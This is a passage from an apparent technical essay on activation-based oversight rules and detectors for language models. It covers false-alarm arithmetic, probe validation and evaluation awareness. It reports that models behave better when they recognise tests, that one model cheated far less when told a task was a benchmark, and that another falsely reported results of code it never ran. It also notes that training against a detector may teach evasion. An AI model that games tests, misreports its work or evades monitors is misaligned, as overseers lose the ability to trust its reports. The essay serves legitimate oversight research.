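The order reversed on ordinary conversations. On UltraChat, a set of instructional chats, GAVEL flagged 8.8% of conversations and the classifier flagged 3%. On DialogSum, a set of everyday dialogues, GAVEL flagged 0.8% and the classifier flagged 0%. This may be because people often ask for written material in instructional chats, and "create content" appears in four of the nine rules. The test on related conversations was meant to be difficult, but it covered only subjects close to each rule.

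The elections rule is the clearest example of a condition that is too broad. "Create content AND electoral politics" describes propaganda, but also a newspaper report, a civics worksheet and an honest campaign leaflet. Rozenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to classify the text of the same conversations. With the definitions behind the rules, it caught 85% of the propaganda but also flagged 30% of the harmless election conversations. Without the definitions, it caught 66% of the propaganda and flagged none of the harmless conversations. GAVEL flagged only 1% to 2% of the harmless ones. Its detectors may respond to something narrower than their names suggest, or GPT-4 may have applied "create content" more loosely.

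The researchers also wrote a rule for a new case, in which a model secretly promotes a medical service while seeming to give neutral advice. The rule combined healthcare with deception or promotion, and with trust-building or role-playing. It caught 73% of 250 such conversations and flagged 1% of 100 harmless ones, while GPT-4 caught 24% and flagged none. In another test, an automated tool wrote the elements and rules for four existing sets of harmful text, and these rules caught between 76% and 98% of each set. Rozenfeld and colleagues give no false-alarm rates for these rules, so some could be as broad as the elections rule.

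### Conditional activation steering

Researchers had already written simple rules over activations. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) found one direction for each category of request and another that makes a model refuse. When a prompt's activations were close enough to a category's direction, they added the refusal direction. This let them write rules such as "if the input is about hate speech or adult content, then refuse."

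With a single condition for harmful requests, one Qwen model's refusal rate rose from 45.8% to 90.7% on harmful requests and from 0% to 2.2% on harmless ones. The conditions were whole categories, such as crime planning, whereas GAVEL builds its categories from smaller parts.

Lee and colleagues did use NOT, by reversing the comparison with the threshold. This let them write the rule "if the input is not about legal advice, then refuse", which keeps a specialized assistant to its subject. Such rules also refused kinds of request that were missing from the training data. They worked better when the permitted category was very different in meaning from the others, so restricting a model to hate speech worked better than restricting it to legal opinions. This matters for real assistants, whose permitted subjects usually have unclear boundaries. A legal assistant with this rule would refuse every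 legal question that its detector failed to recognize.

### Letting a program choose the rule

An author with labelled examples can also have a program search for a rule. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) did this with sparse autoencoder features for Gemma-2-9B, on 24 of the classification tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues used. For each task, the program ranked features by how much more often they fired on one class than on the other, then looked for a short logical rule using the top-ranked ones.

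The rules used 3.8 features on average and were 80.5% accurate. A probe on all 16,000 features of one dictionary was 81.7% accurate, and the best probe on raw activations was 83.8%. The rules had an advantage because they could use any layer and any token, while the probes read only the last token at one layer. When the rules were also limited to the last token at one layer, they were 7.6 points less accurate than the probe on features. The logical form seems to reduce accuracy little, since more flexible classifiers trained on the same few features were no more accurate.

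The results depended on the type of concept. For tasks such as detecting spam, where the answer depends on what appears in the text, the rules were 2.6 points more accurate than the probe on features. For tasks that depend on how sentences relate, such as judging whether two questions ask the same thing, the rules were 5.6 points less accurate. The threats rule also involves a relation, since it has to distinguish the model's own threats from those in text a user has pasted in.

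A short rule can also be easy to read but make no sense. One rule for judging whether a passage answers a question used features labelled as intellectual property, social activism and emergencies. The labels may be wrong, or the program may have found accidental patterns in the data. Either way, a reviewer who saw the rule fire would learn little about why it fired.

### How errors combine

A rule's accuracy can be very different from the accuracy of its detectors. The table assumes that the detectors make mistakes independently.

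| Rule | Each detector | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten features joined with OR | 1% false alarms | 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% false alarms |
| Three concepts joined with AND | 90% recall | 0.9³ = 73% recall |
| One concept anywhere in 1,000 tokens | Wrong on one token in 1,000 | 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63% of conversations flagged wrongly |

The first row applies when a dictionary has divided threats among ten narrow features. The rule's author needs all ten to catch every kind of threat, but each one adds false alarms. To keep the total false-alarm rate at 1%, each feature would have to fire wrongly on no more than about 0.1% of conversations.

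AND has the opposite effect. The rule fires only if every detector does, so each added concept lowers both recall and the number of false alarms. If two detectors each fire wrongly on 1% of conversations, independently of each other, both do so on one in 10,000. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes the same trade-off in systems that flag people who match a list of attributes. Requiring more matches reduces false alarms, but beyond some point the system misses enough real targets to offset part of the gain.

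An AND rule reduces false alarms this much only when both concepts are absent from the conversation. When someone asks an ordinary tax question, the taxation detector correctly fires, so the tax-scam rule depends entirely on the threat detector. If that detector wrongly fires on 1% of ordinary tax conversations, the rule will flag 1% of them. An accountant would therefore get false alarms at a much higher rate than the overall average.

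The third row matters for any rule that, like GAVEL's, looks for a concept across a whole conversation, because each token is another chance for a false alarm. If each of *n* opportunities has a false-alarm probability *p*, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ (Gao, 2026, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*). A rate of 5% per opportunity becomes 40% over ten. To keep false alarms to 1% of 1,000-token conversations, a detector can raise a false alarm on only about one token in 100,000.

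One remedy, which Spanioli and David allow in their rules, is to require that a feature fire at least twice, so that a single stray token can't trigger the rule. For the detector in the third row, this would reduce false alarms from 63% to 26% of conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that one common type of probe, trained on short prompts, fired too often on long ones. One of the paper's alternatives computes a weighted average of the probe's scores over every window of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

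Putting NOT before a concept reverses the effect of errors in detecting it. Suppose the rule is "threaten AND NOT fiction", and the dictionary's general fiction feature doesn't fire on screenplays because a separate screenplay feature has absorbed them. A violent screenplay will then cause a false alarm, whereas absorption in a positive clause such as "threaten" would cause a miss. A fiction feature that fires too often, such as on any dialogue, could cause misses by suppressing alerts about real threats.

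Even a good detector can cause many errors when used this way. If 2% of conversations are fiction containing threats, and the fiction detector recognizes 90% of them, the 10% it misses still produce up to 2,000 false alarms per million conversations.

### When errors are correlated

Detectors that read the same activations often fail on the same conversations, and all of GAVEL's elements share one network. Gao notes that without independence, the false-alarm rate of an OR rule can lie anywhere between *p* and *np*, capped at 100%. For the ten features, the range is from 1%, if they all make the same mistakes, to 10%, if their mistakes never coincide. The recall of the three concepts joined with AND can range from 70% to 90%.

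Correlation therefore makes both of those results better than independence would suggest, but it weakens AND's protection against false alarms. Two detectors that each fire wrongly on 1% of conversations could both fire wrongly on as many as 1%, a hundred times the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent. For example, if heated arguments set off both the "threaten" and "hate speech" detectors, requiring both to fire won't prevent many of those false alarms.

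Errors on neighbouring tokens are probably correlated too, because neighbouring tokens tend to have similar activations. If the detector that is wrong on one token in 1,000 makes its mistakes in runs of 20 tokens, it will wrongly flag only about 5% of 1,000-token conversations instead of 63%. Requiring it to fire twice would then prevent almost none of these false flags, since nearly every run would meet that requirement. An author can't calculate a rule's accuracy from its detectors' error rates alone and has to run the complete rule on whole conversations to measure it.

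### When violations are rare

Precision also falls as violations become rarer, as it did for the earlier rule "A or B" when only one message in 1,000 was a threat. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the general formula, which it applies to detectors of AI-generated media:

precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate)

Violations of an oversight rule may be rarer still. Suppose 100 in a million conversations violate the rule, and it catches 95 of them. At GAVEL's false-alarm rate on UltraChat, it would also flag 87,991 harmless conversations, so about one alert in 900 would be real. Reading all the alerts at one minute each would take nearly 1,500 hours.

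| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million conversations | Real alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8% (GAVEL on UltraChat) | 87,991 | 1 in 927 |
| 0.8% (GAVEL on DialogSum) | 7,999 | 1 in 85 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 2 |

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is achievable in some settings. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which tests probes for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sets their thresholds so that they refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats. But establishing such a low rate takes a large test. If a rule causes no false alarms in 500 harmless conversations, its true rate could still be as high as 0.6% at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 6,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations.

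A high AUC doesn't guarantee good recall at such a low false-alarm rate. Gao tested a monitor for prompts about high-stakes situations that had an AUC of 0.957. It caught only 64% of those prompts when its threshold was set to keep false alarms within 5%. It flagged just 0.7% of the other prompts, well below that limit, but even that would be too many if violations were as rare as in the table.

A second check can remove many of the false alarms. Kramár and colleagues let a probe decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to a language model. They needed the language model for less than 10% of prompts, and the combination missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone. Their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now uses in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

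In the example with 88,086 alerts, suppose a second check keeps 95% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones. About 90 real alerts and 880 false ones remain, so one in 11 is real. This again assumes that the rule and the second check make independent errors. If the same violent screenplays mislead both, many more false alarms will remain.

### Narrow and broad concepts

Rozenfeld and colleagues warn that overly narrow concepts make rules unwieldy, while overly broad ones bring back the false alarms the rules were meant to avoid. They advise starting from a violation more specific than "all phone scams", such as using a model to automate a financial scam by phone, and defining only the few concepts needed to describe it.

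Narrow concepts let an author say exactly what a rule covers, but it may take many of them to cover a whole category. The romance-scam rule already uses 11 of GAVEL's 23 elements. Dictionary features can be much narrower. In Zhang and colleagues' study of first letters, a median of 579 features in a large dictionary covered only part of what one feature covered in a smaller dictionary. If each of 579 features fired wrongly on one conversation in 10,000, independently of the others, a rule that joined them with OR would wrongly flag 5.6% of conversations. A reviewer would also struggle to notice a feature that didn't belong.

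Broad concepts keep rules short but make them flag innocent text, as the elections rule could. Its author could add a third clause, such as "makes false claims", to exclude honest leaflets and news reports. That would require another detector and lower recall. For example, the rule would miss propaganda that misleads people using only true statements.

Another option is to treat "threatens someone over unpaid taxes" as a single concept and train one detector for it. The training examples could include villains' threats followed by tax questions as near misses, to teach the detector that the threat has to be about the taxes. But the rule's author would have to collect those examples just for this detector, which would be of little use in other rules. Separate concepts are more practical when many rules will share them, but a single detector is worth the extra work when the relation between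 the concepts is what makes the conversation a violation.

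## Checking the rule and keeping it valid when the model changes

Developers often update their models, and an update can break a rule even if nobody has edited it. How easily an auditor can notice the break depends on what the rule's author used to represent "threatening".

### What a rule can refer to

| The rule refers to | What an auditor can verify | After a model update |
|---|---|---|
| A numbered feature, such as "feature 48,213 above 5" | That the system computed this feature and applied this threshold; its meaning needs separate tests | The number means nothing in a new dictionary |
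| A group of features | The same, plus how many threats the group covers | A new dictionary may divide threats differently |
| A trained detector and its example set | How the detector scores on those examples and on new ones | The developer can train a new detector on the same texts |
| A built-in bottleneck concept | The training labels, the score's accuracy, and whether information about threats bypasses the score | The developer can train the concept in again, but has to repeat the tests |
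| Outward behaviour | Whether a transcript fits the written description | The description still applies |

A feature's number is only its position in a dictionary. The reconstruction is a sum, so swapping features 12 and 48,213 along with their weights would change only their numbers. A retrained dictionary may not contain the same features, since different random starting weights can produce different ones. If the developer updates the model but keeps the old dictionary, feature 48,213 has the same weights but receives different activations, so its label may no longer fit.

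Rozenfeld and colleagues point out that people can share GAVEL's example sets and reuse them with other models, because the sets consist only of text. A new model needs its own activations and trained detector, but the rule's author can keep the examples and the rules. GAVEL also accepts private example sets alongside public ones, so an auditor could use a private set to test a detector on texts that the developer has never seen.

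Some labels, such as those for deception, need to be redone for each model. A false statement is a lie only if the model has learned that it is false, and a new model may have learned things that the old one hadn't. A blackmail letter can keep its label as a threat, because that label doesn't depend on the model.

### Recall for each kind of threat

The first check is whether the detector catches every kind of threat the rule is meant to cover, because overall recall can be high even when the detector misses many threats of one kind.

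| Kind of threat | Examples | Recall | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open threats of violence | 900 | 95% | 855 | 45 |
| Veiled blackmail | 100 | 45% | 45 | 55 |
| All threats | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 100 |

The detector has 90% recall overall but misses most of the blackmail. Blackmail makes up a tenth of the examples and more than half of the misses. If blackmail grew to half of all threats, overall recall would fall to 70% even if the detector stayed the same.

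A random sample of threats is a poor way to find such a gap. Among 100 threats, only about ten would be blackmail, and if the rule caught four of them, its true recall could plausibly be anything from 12% to 74%. With 100 blackmail examples, the range narrows to about 35% to 55%. The author should therefore collect a similar number of examples of each kind of threat, including the rare kinds.

Kramár and colleagues found gaps like this in detectors for requests to help with cyberattacks. Their long prompts hid an attack request in a lot of code, and their multi-turn conversations revealed the harmful purpose gradually. The near misses were short, legitimate security questions, such as how a well-known data breach happened.

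| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Near misses flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 14% | 99% | 63% | 11% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 36% | 10% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 29% | 7% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe using ten-token windows | 9% | 3% | 26% | 7% | 1.2% |
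| Attention probe using only the strongest tokens | 8% | 0% | 3% | 17% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 9% | 6% | 14% | 14% | 0.7% |

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily. The ordinary attention probe caught 90% of short attacks but only 12% of long ones. Its overall error was still just 3.5%, because Kramár and colleagues' combined score counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. They say attention probes fire too often on long prompts, but in these results all the probe's errors on them were misses.

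Adding long prompts to the training data nearly eliminated the misses on long attacks but made training 22 times as expensive. The probe with ten-token windows did almost as well after training only on short prompts. It still missed 42% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as part of a story.

### False alarms on near misses and ordinary traffic

The probe that used only the strongest tokens flagged every long attack, but it also flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts, compared with 2% of ordinary short ones. Different kinds of ordinary traffic, such as long documents, code and other languages, therefore need separate tests too.

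A detector can wrongly flag a tenth of near misses and still be usable, because near misses are a small part of what a model handles. Its false-alarm rate has to be far lower on ordinary traffic, which makes up nearly all the rest. Kramár and colleagues therefore counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a near miss.

They also set the detectors' thresholds on one kind of ordinary traffic, unrelated to coding, and then tested the detectors on coding prompts. A threshold chosen on the test data would have looked better than it was.

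### Agreement between independently trained detectors

Labelled examples cover only the kinds of threat somebody thought of. Running two detectors on the same unlabelled conversations can give a rough idea of what they miss.

Suppose reviewers confirm 60 real threats among one detector's alerts and 50 among the other's, and 30 threats are on both lists. The second detector caught 30 of the 60 threats the first one found, which suggests it catches about half of all threats. If its 50 threats are about half of the total, there are about 100 threats. The two lists contain 80 different threats, so about 20 escaped both detectors.

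This calculation assumes that the detectors make independent errors. If both tend to miss veiled blackmail, they will agree more often than independent detectors would, and the estimate of missed threats will be too low. Two detectors trained on the same examples from different random starting points are the least independent, because any flaw in the examples affects both. It is better to have different people write the two example sets, and better still if one detector uses the model's activations and the other uses only its text.

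Comparing starting points still helps show how much a result depends on chance. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 starting points and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. This lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average. Choosing a better type of probe made a much bigger difference, cutting the error of a typical run from 6.4% to 2.5%.

### Testing again after every update

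A model update can make a detector's threshold unsuitable even if the detector still ranks messages in the same order. Suppose harmless messages have an average score of 0 and threats an average of 4, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the rule flags messages that score above 3. The table shows what happens if an update shifts every score by the same amount.

| Change in every score | False-alarm rate | Recall |
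|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13% | 84% |
| Up by 1 | 2.3% | 98% |
| Down by 1 | 0.003% | 50% |

The AUROC is 0.998 in all three cases, so an auditor who checked only that would see no problem. Reviewers would notice an upward shift because they would get 17 times as many false alarms. A downward shift is more dangerous because alerts become rarer and the model appears to have improved. Rerunning the example set at the existing threshold would reveal either shift.

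Few of the studies described so far directly test whether a detector still works after the model changes. For their main results, Kramár and colleagues varied the prompts and kept the model the same. Tillman and Mossing trained a dictionary on 136 billion tokens of activations from GPT-4o's base model, then continued training it on 7.7 billion tokens from the chat version. This suggests that a developer can adapt a dictionary to a new version of a model with about 6% as much data as the original training used, but it doesn't show that each feature keeps its meaning.

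Concepts also appear to become more or less active during training. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, the report on safety tests released with the model, Anthropic found that the model's awareness of being graded increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. A detector tested on an early version may therefore receive quite different activations from the released model.

The safest approach is to treat a detector as unvalidated after each model update until it passes the earlier checks again. Developers should also keep the detector out of training. If they penalize the model whenever the detector fires, the model may learn to make threats that the detector misses.

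### How Anthropic studies awareness of being tested

Anthropic's system cards are the fullest public record of a developer using internal concepts to assess its own models. They focus most on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaved well only when it recognized a test, its test results would be misleading.

In 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal representations of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the model's card, both in scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving and in longer audits. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, it compared six steering conditions, according to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*. The researchers used contrastive vectors for test awareness, sensitivity to monitoring, and pretending to be aligned. A contrastive vector is the difference between average activations on contrasting sets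 of prompts.

Suppressing these made the model more willing to help with misuse and follow harmful instructions, but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. The steered model still misbehaved less than two earlier models did without steering, so the effect was moderate. Attributing it to test awareness also requires adding random directions of the same size as a control, since any disturbance to the activations might weaken a model's refusals.

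The same summary reports that the model's internals showed awareness of being tested in about 29% of audit scenarios, and suggests that behaviour in the other 71% is a more reliable guide. That depends on the detector's recall. If the detector caught only 60% of the cases of awareness and raised no false alarms, the model would have been aware of the test in 48% of all scenarios, and in about 27% of those treated as more reliable.

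More recent models seem to be more aware of being tested. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic concluded that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though this had so far affected behaviour only modestly. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness appeared to affect what the model did in 35% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, which was released in November 2026.

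To get these figures, an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect the awareness to a particular choice. The essay objects that the card barely estimates the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because any finding that awareness influenced a choice is a causal claim based on readings alone. Suppressing the awareness and checking whether the choice changes would be a better test. An increase from 35% to 43% could also come partly from changes in the investigator, the tools or the judge. Running the whole procedure on a fixed set of labelled transcripts would help rule out those causes.

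### Descriptions in free text

All the methods so far require a list of concepts or labelled examples. Newer methods instead describe in words whatever a model's activations contain. One of these, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Anthropic tried activation oracles on Claude Opus 4.6, alongside sparse autoencoder features.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how researchers studied Claude Mythos 5.1 with a natural language autoencoder, a method that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni, Ong and colleagues introduced the same year. The autoencoder writes an explanation of the activations at one token. An AI investigator used these explanations to look for places where the model's internal state differed from its output. Claude grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed the groups.

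In one session, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that its second version "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no tools for running code. The explanations at those tokens described the model as inventing the experiment. In another case, the model did well in a long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user. The explanations repeatedly described the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading.

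The main advantage over a dictionary or a set of probes is that nobody has to think of "inventing an experiment" as a concept beforehand. But the same state can produce many wordings, so a rule has no fixed quantity to compare with a threshold. Someone has to turn the text into a score, as the judge does for evaluation awareness, and each step adds errors.

The describing model can also produce false descriptions. In the emotional support conversation, the references to grading appeared at several tokens, so they are less likely to be an isolated error. They could still be a consistent error, because neighbouring activations are similar and could lead to the same false description each time.

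Facts outside the explanation are a stronger check. In the browser game case, the model had no tools in the session, so it never ran the experiment. But this doesn't prove that the model knew so when it wrote the claim, because the describer could have used other information in the activations to infer that the experiment was invented. Researchers could test this by giving the model a similar session in which it does run the code, keeping the final claim the same, and checking whether the explanation changes. The graded exercise is harder to confirm, though much later the model briefly considered in its visible reasoning whether the conversation was a role-play or a test.

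Anthropic applied the method only to transcripts that its behaviour monitoring had already flagged, and all the activations came from an early version of the model. The examples can help explain why the model did something worrying, but they don't show how often the explanations would be wrong on ordinary conversations. A rule's author would need to know that before using the explanations for alerts.

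### When no match is trustworthy

When nothing inside the model passes the checks, the author can write the rule in terms of behaviour, such as "Alert if the model tells someone that harm will follow unless they do what it asks." An auditor can apply this rule by reading a transcript, and its wording stays valid after any model update. A rule against lying has to name something an auditor can check. "Alert if the model reports a test that it didn't run" covers one common form of lying, and the auditor can use the session's log to see whether the model ran the test.

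A signal too unreliable to trigger an action can still help reviewers decide what to read. Suppose 100 of a million conversations contain threats, and reviewers have time to read 1,000. A random sample of that size has only about a one in ten chance of including a threat. If half of the threats are among the 10,000 conversations with the highest scores, a random 1,000 of those will include about five. Anthropic used features this way during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4b*, an automated system flagged transcripts using features for concepts such as reward hacking and deception.

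The reviewers should decide each case from the transcript, without counting a high score as evidence that the model broke the rule. They should also choose some conversations by other means, such as user complaints or a classifier that reads only text. Otherwise, they would never see the kinds of threat the internal signal misses.

Behavioural rules have their own weakness, because a model may behave differently during tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line in the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. This was one artificial task, and the essay calls its results tentative, but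 testing a rule only on benchmarks could greatly understate how many violations it would need to catch in real use. Overseers should therefore also apply the rule to real conversations, and can use internal signs of test awareness to choose which tests to repeat in a more realistic form.
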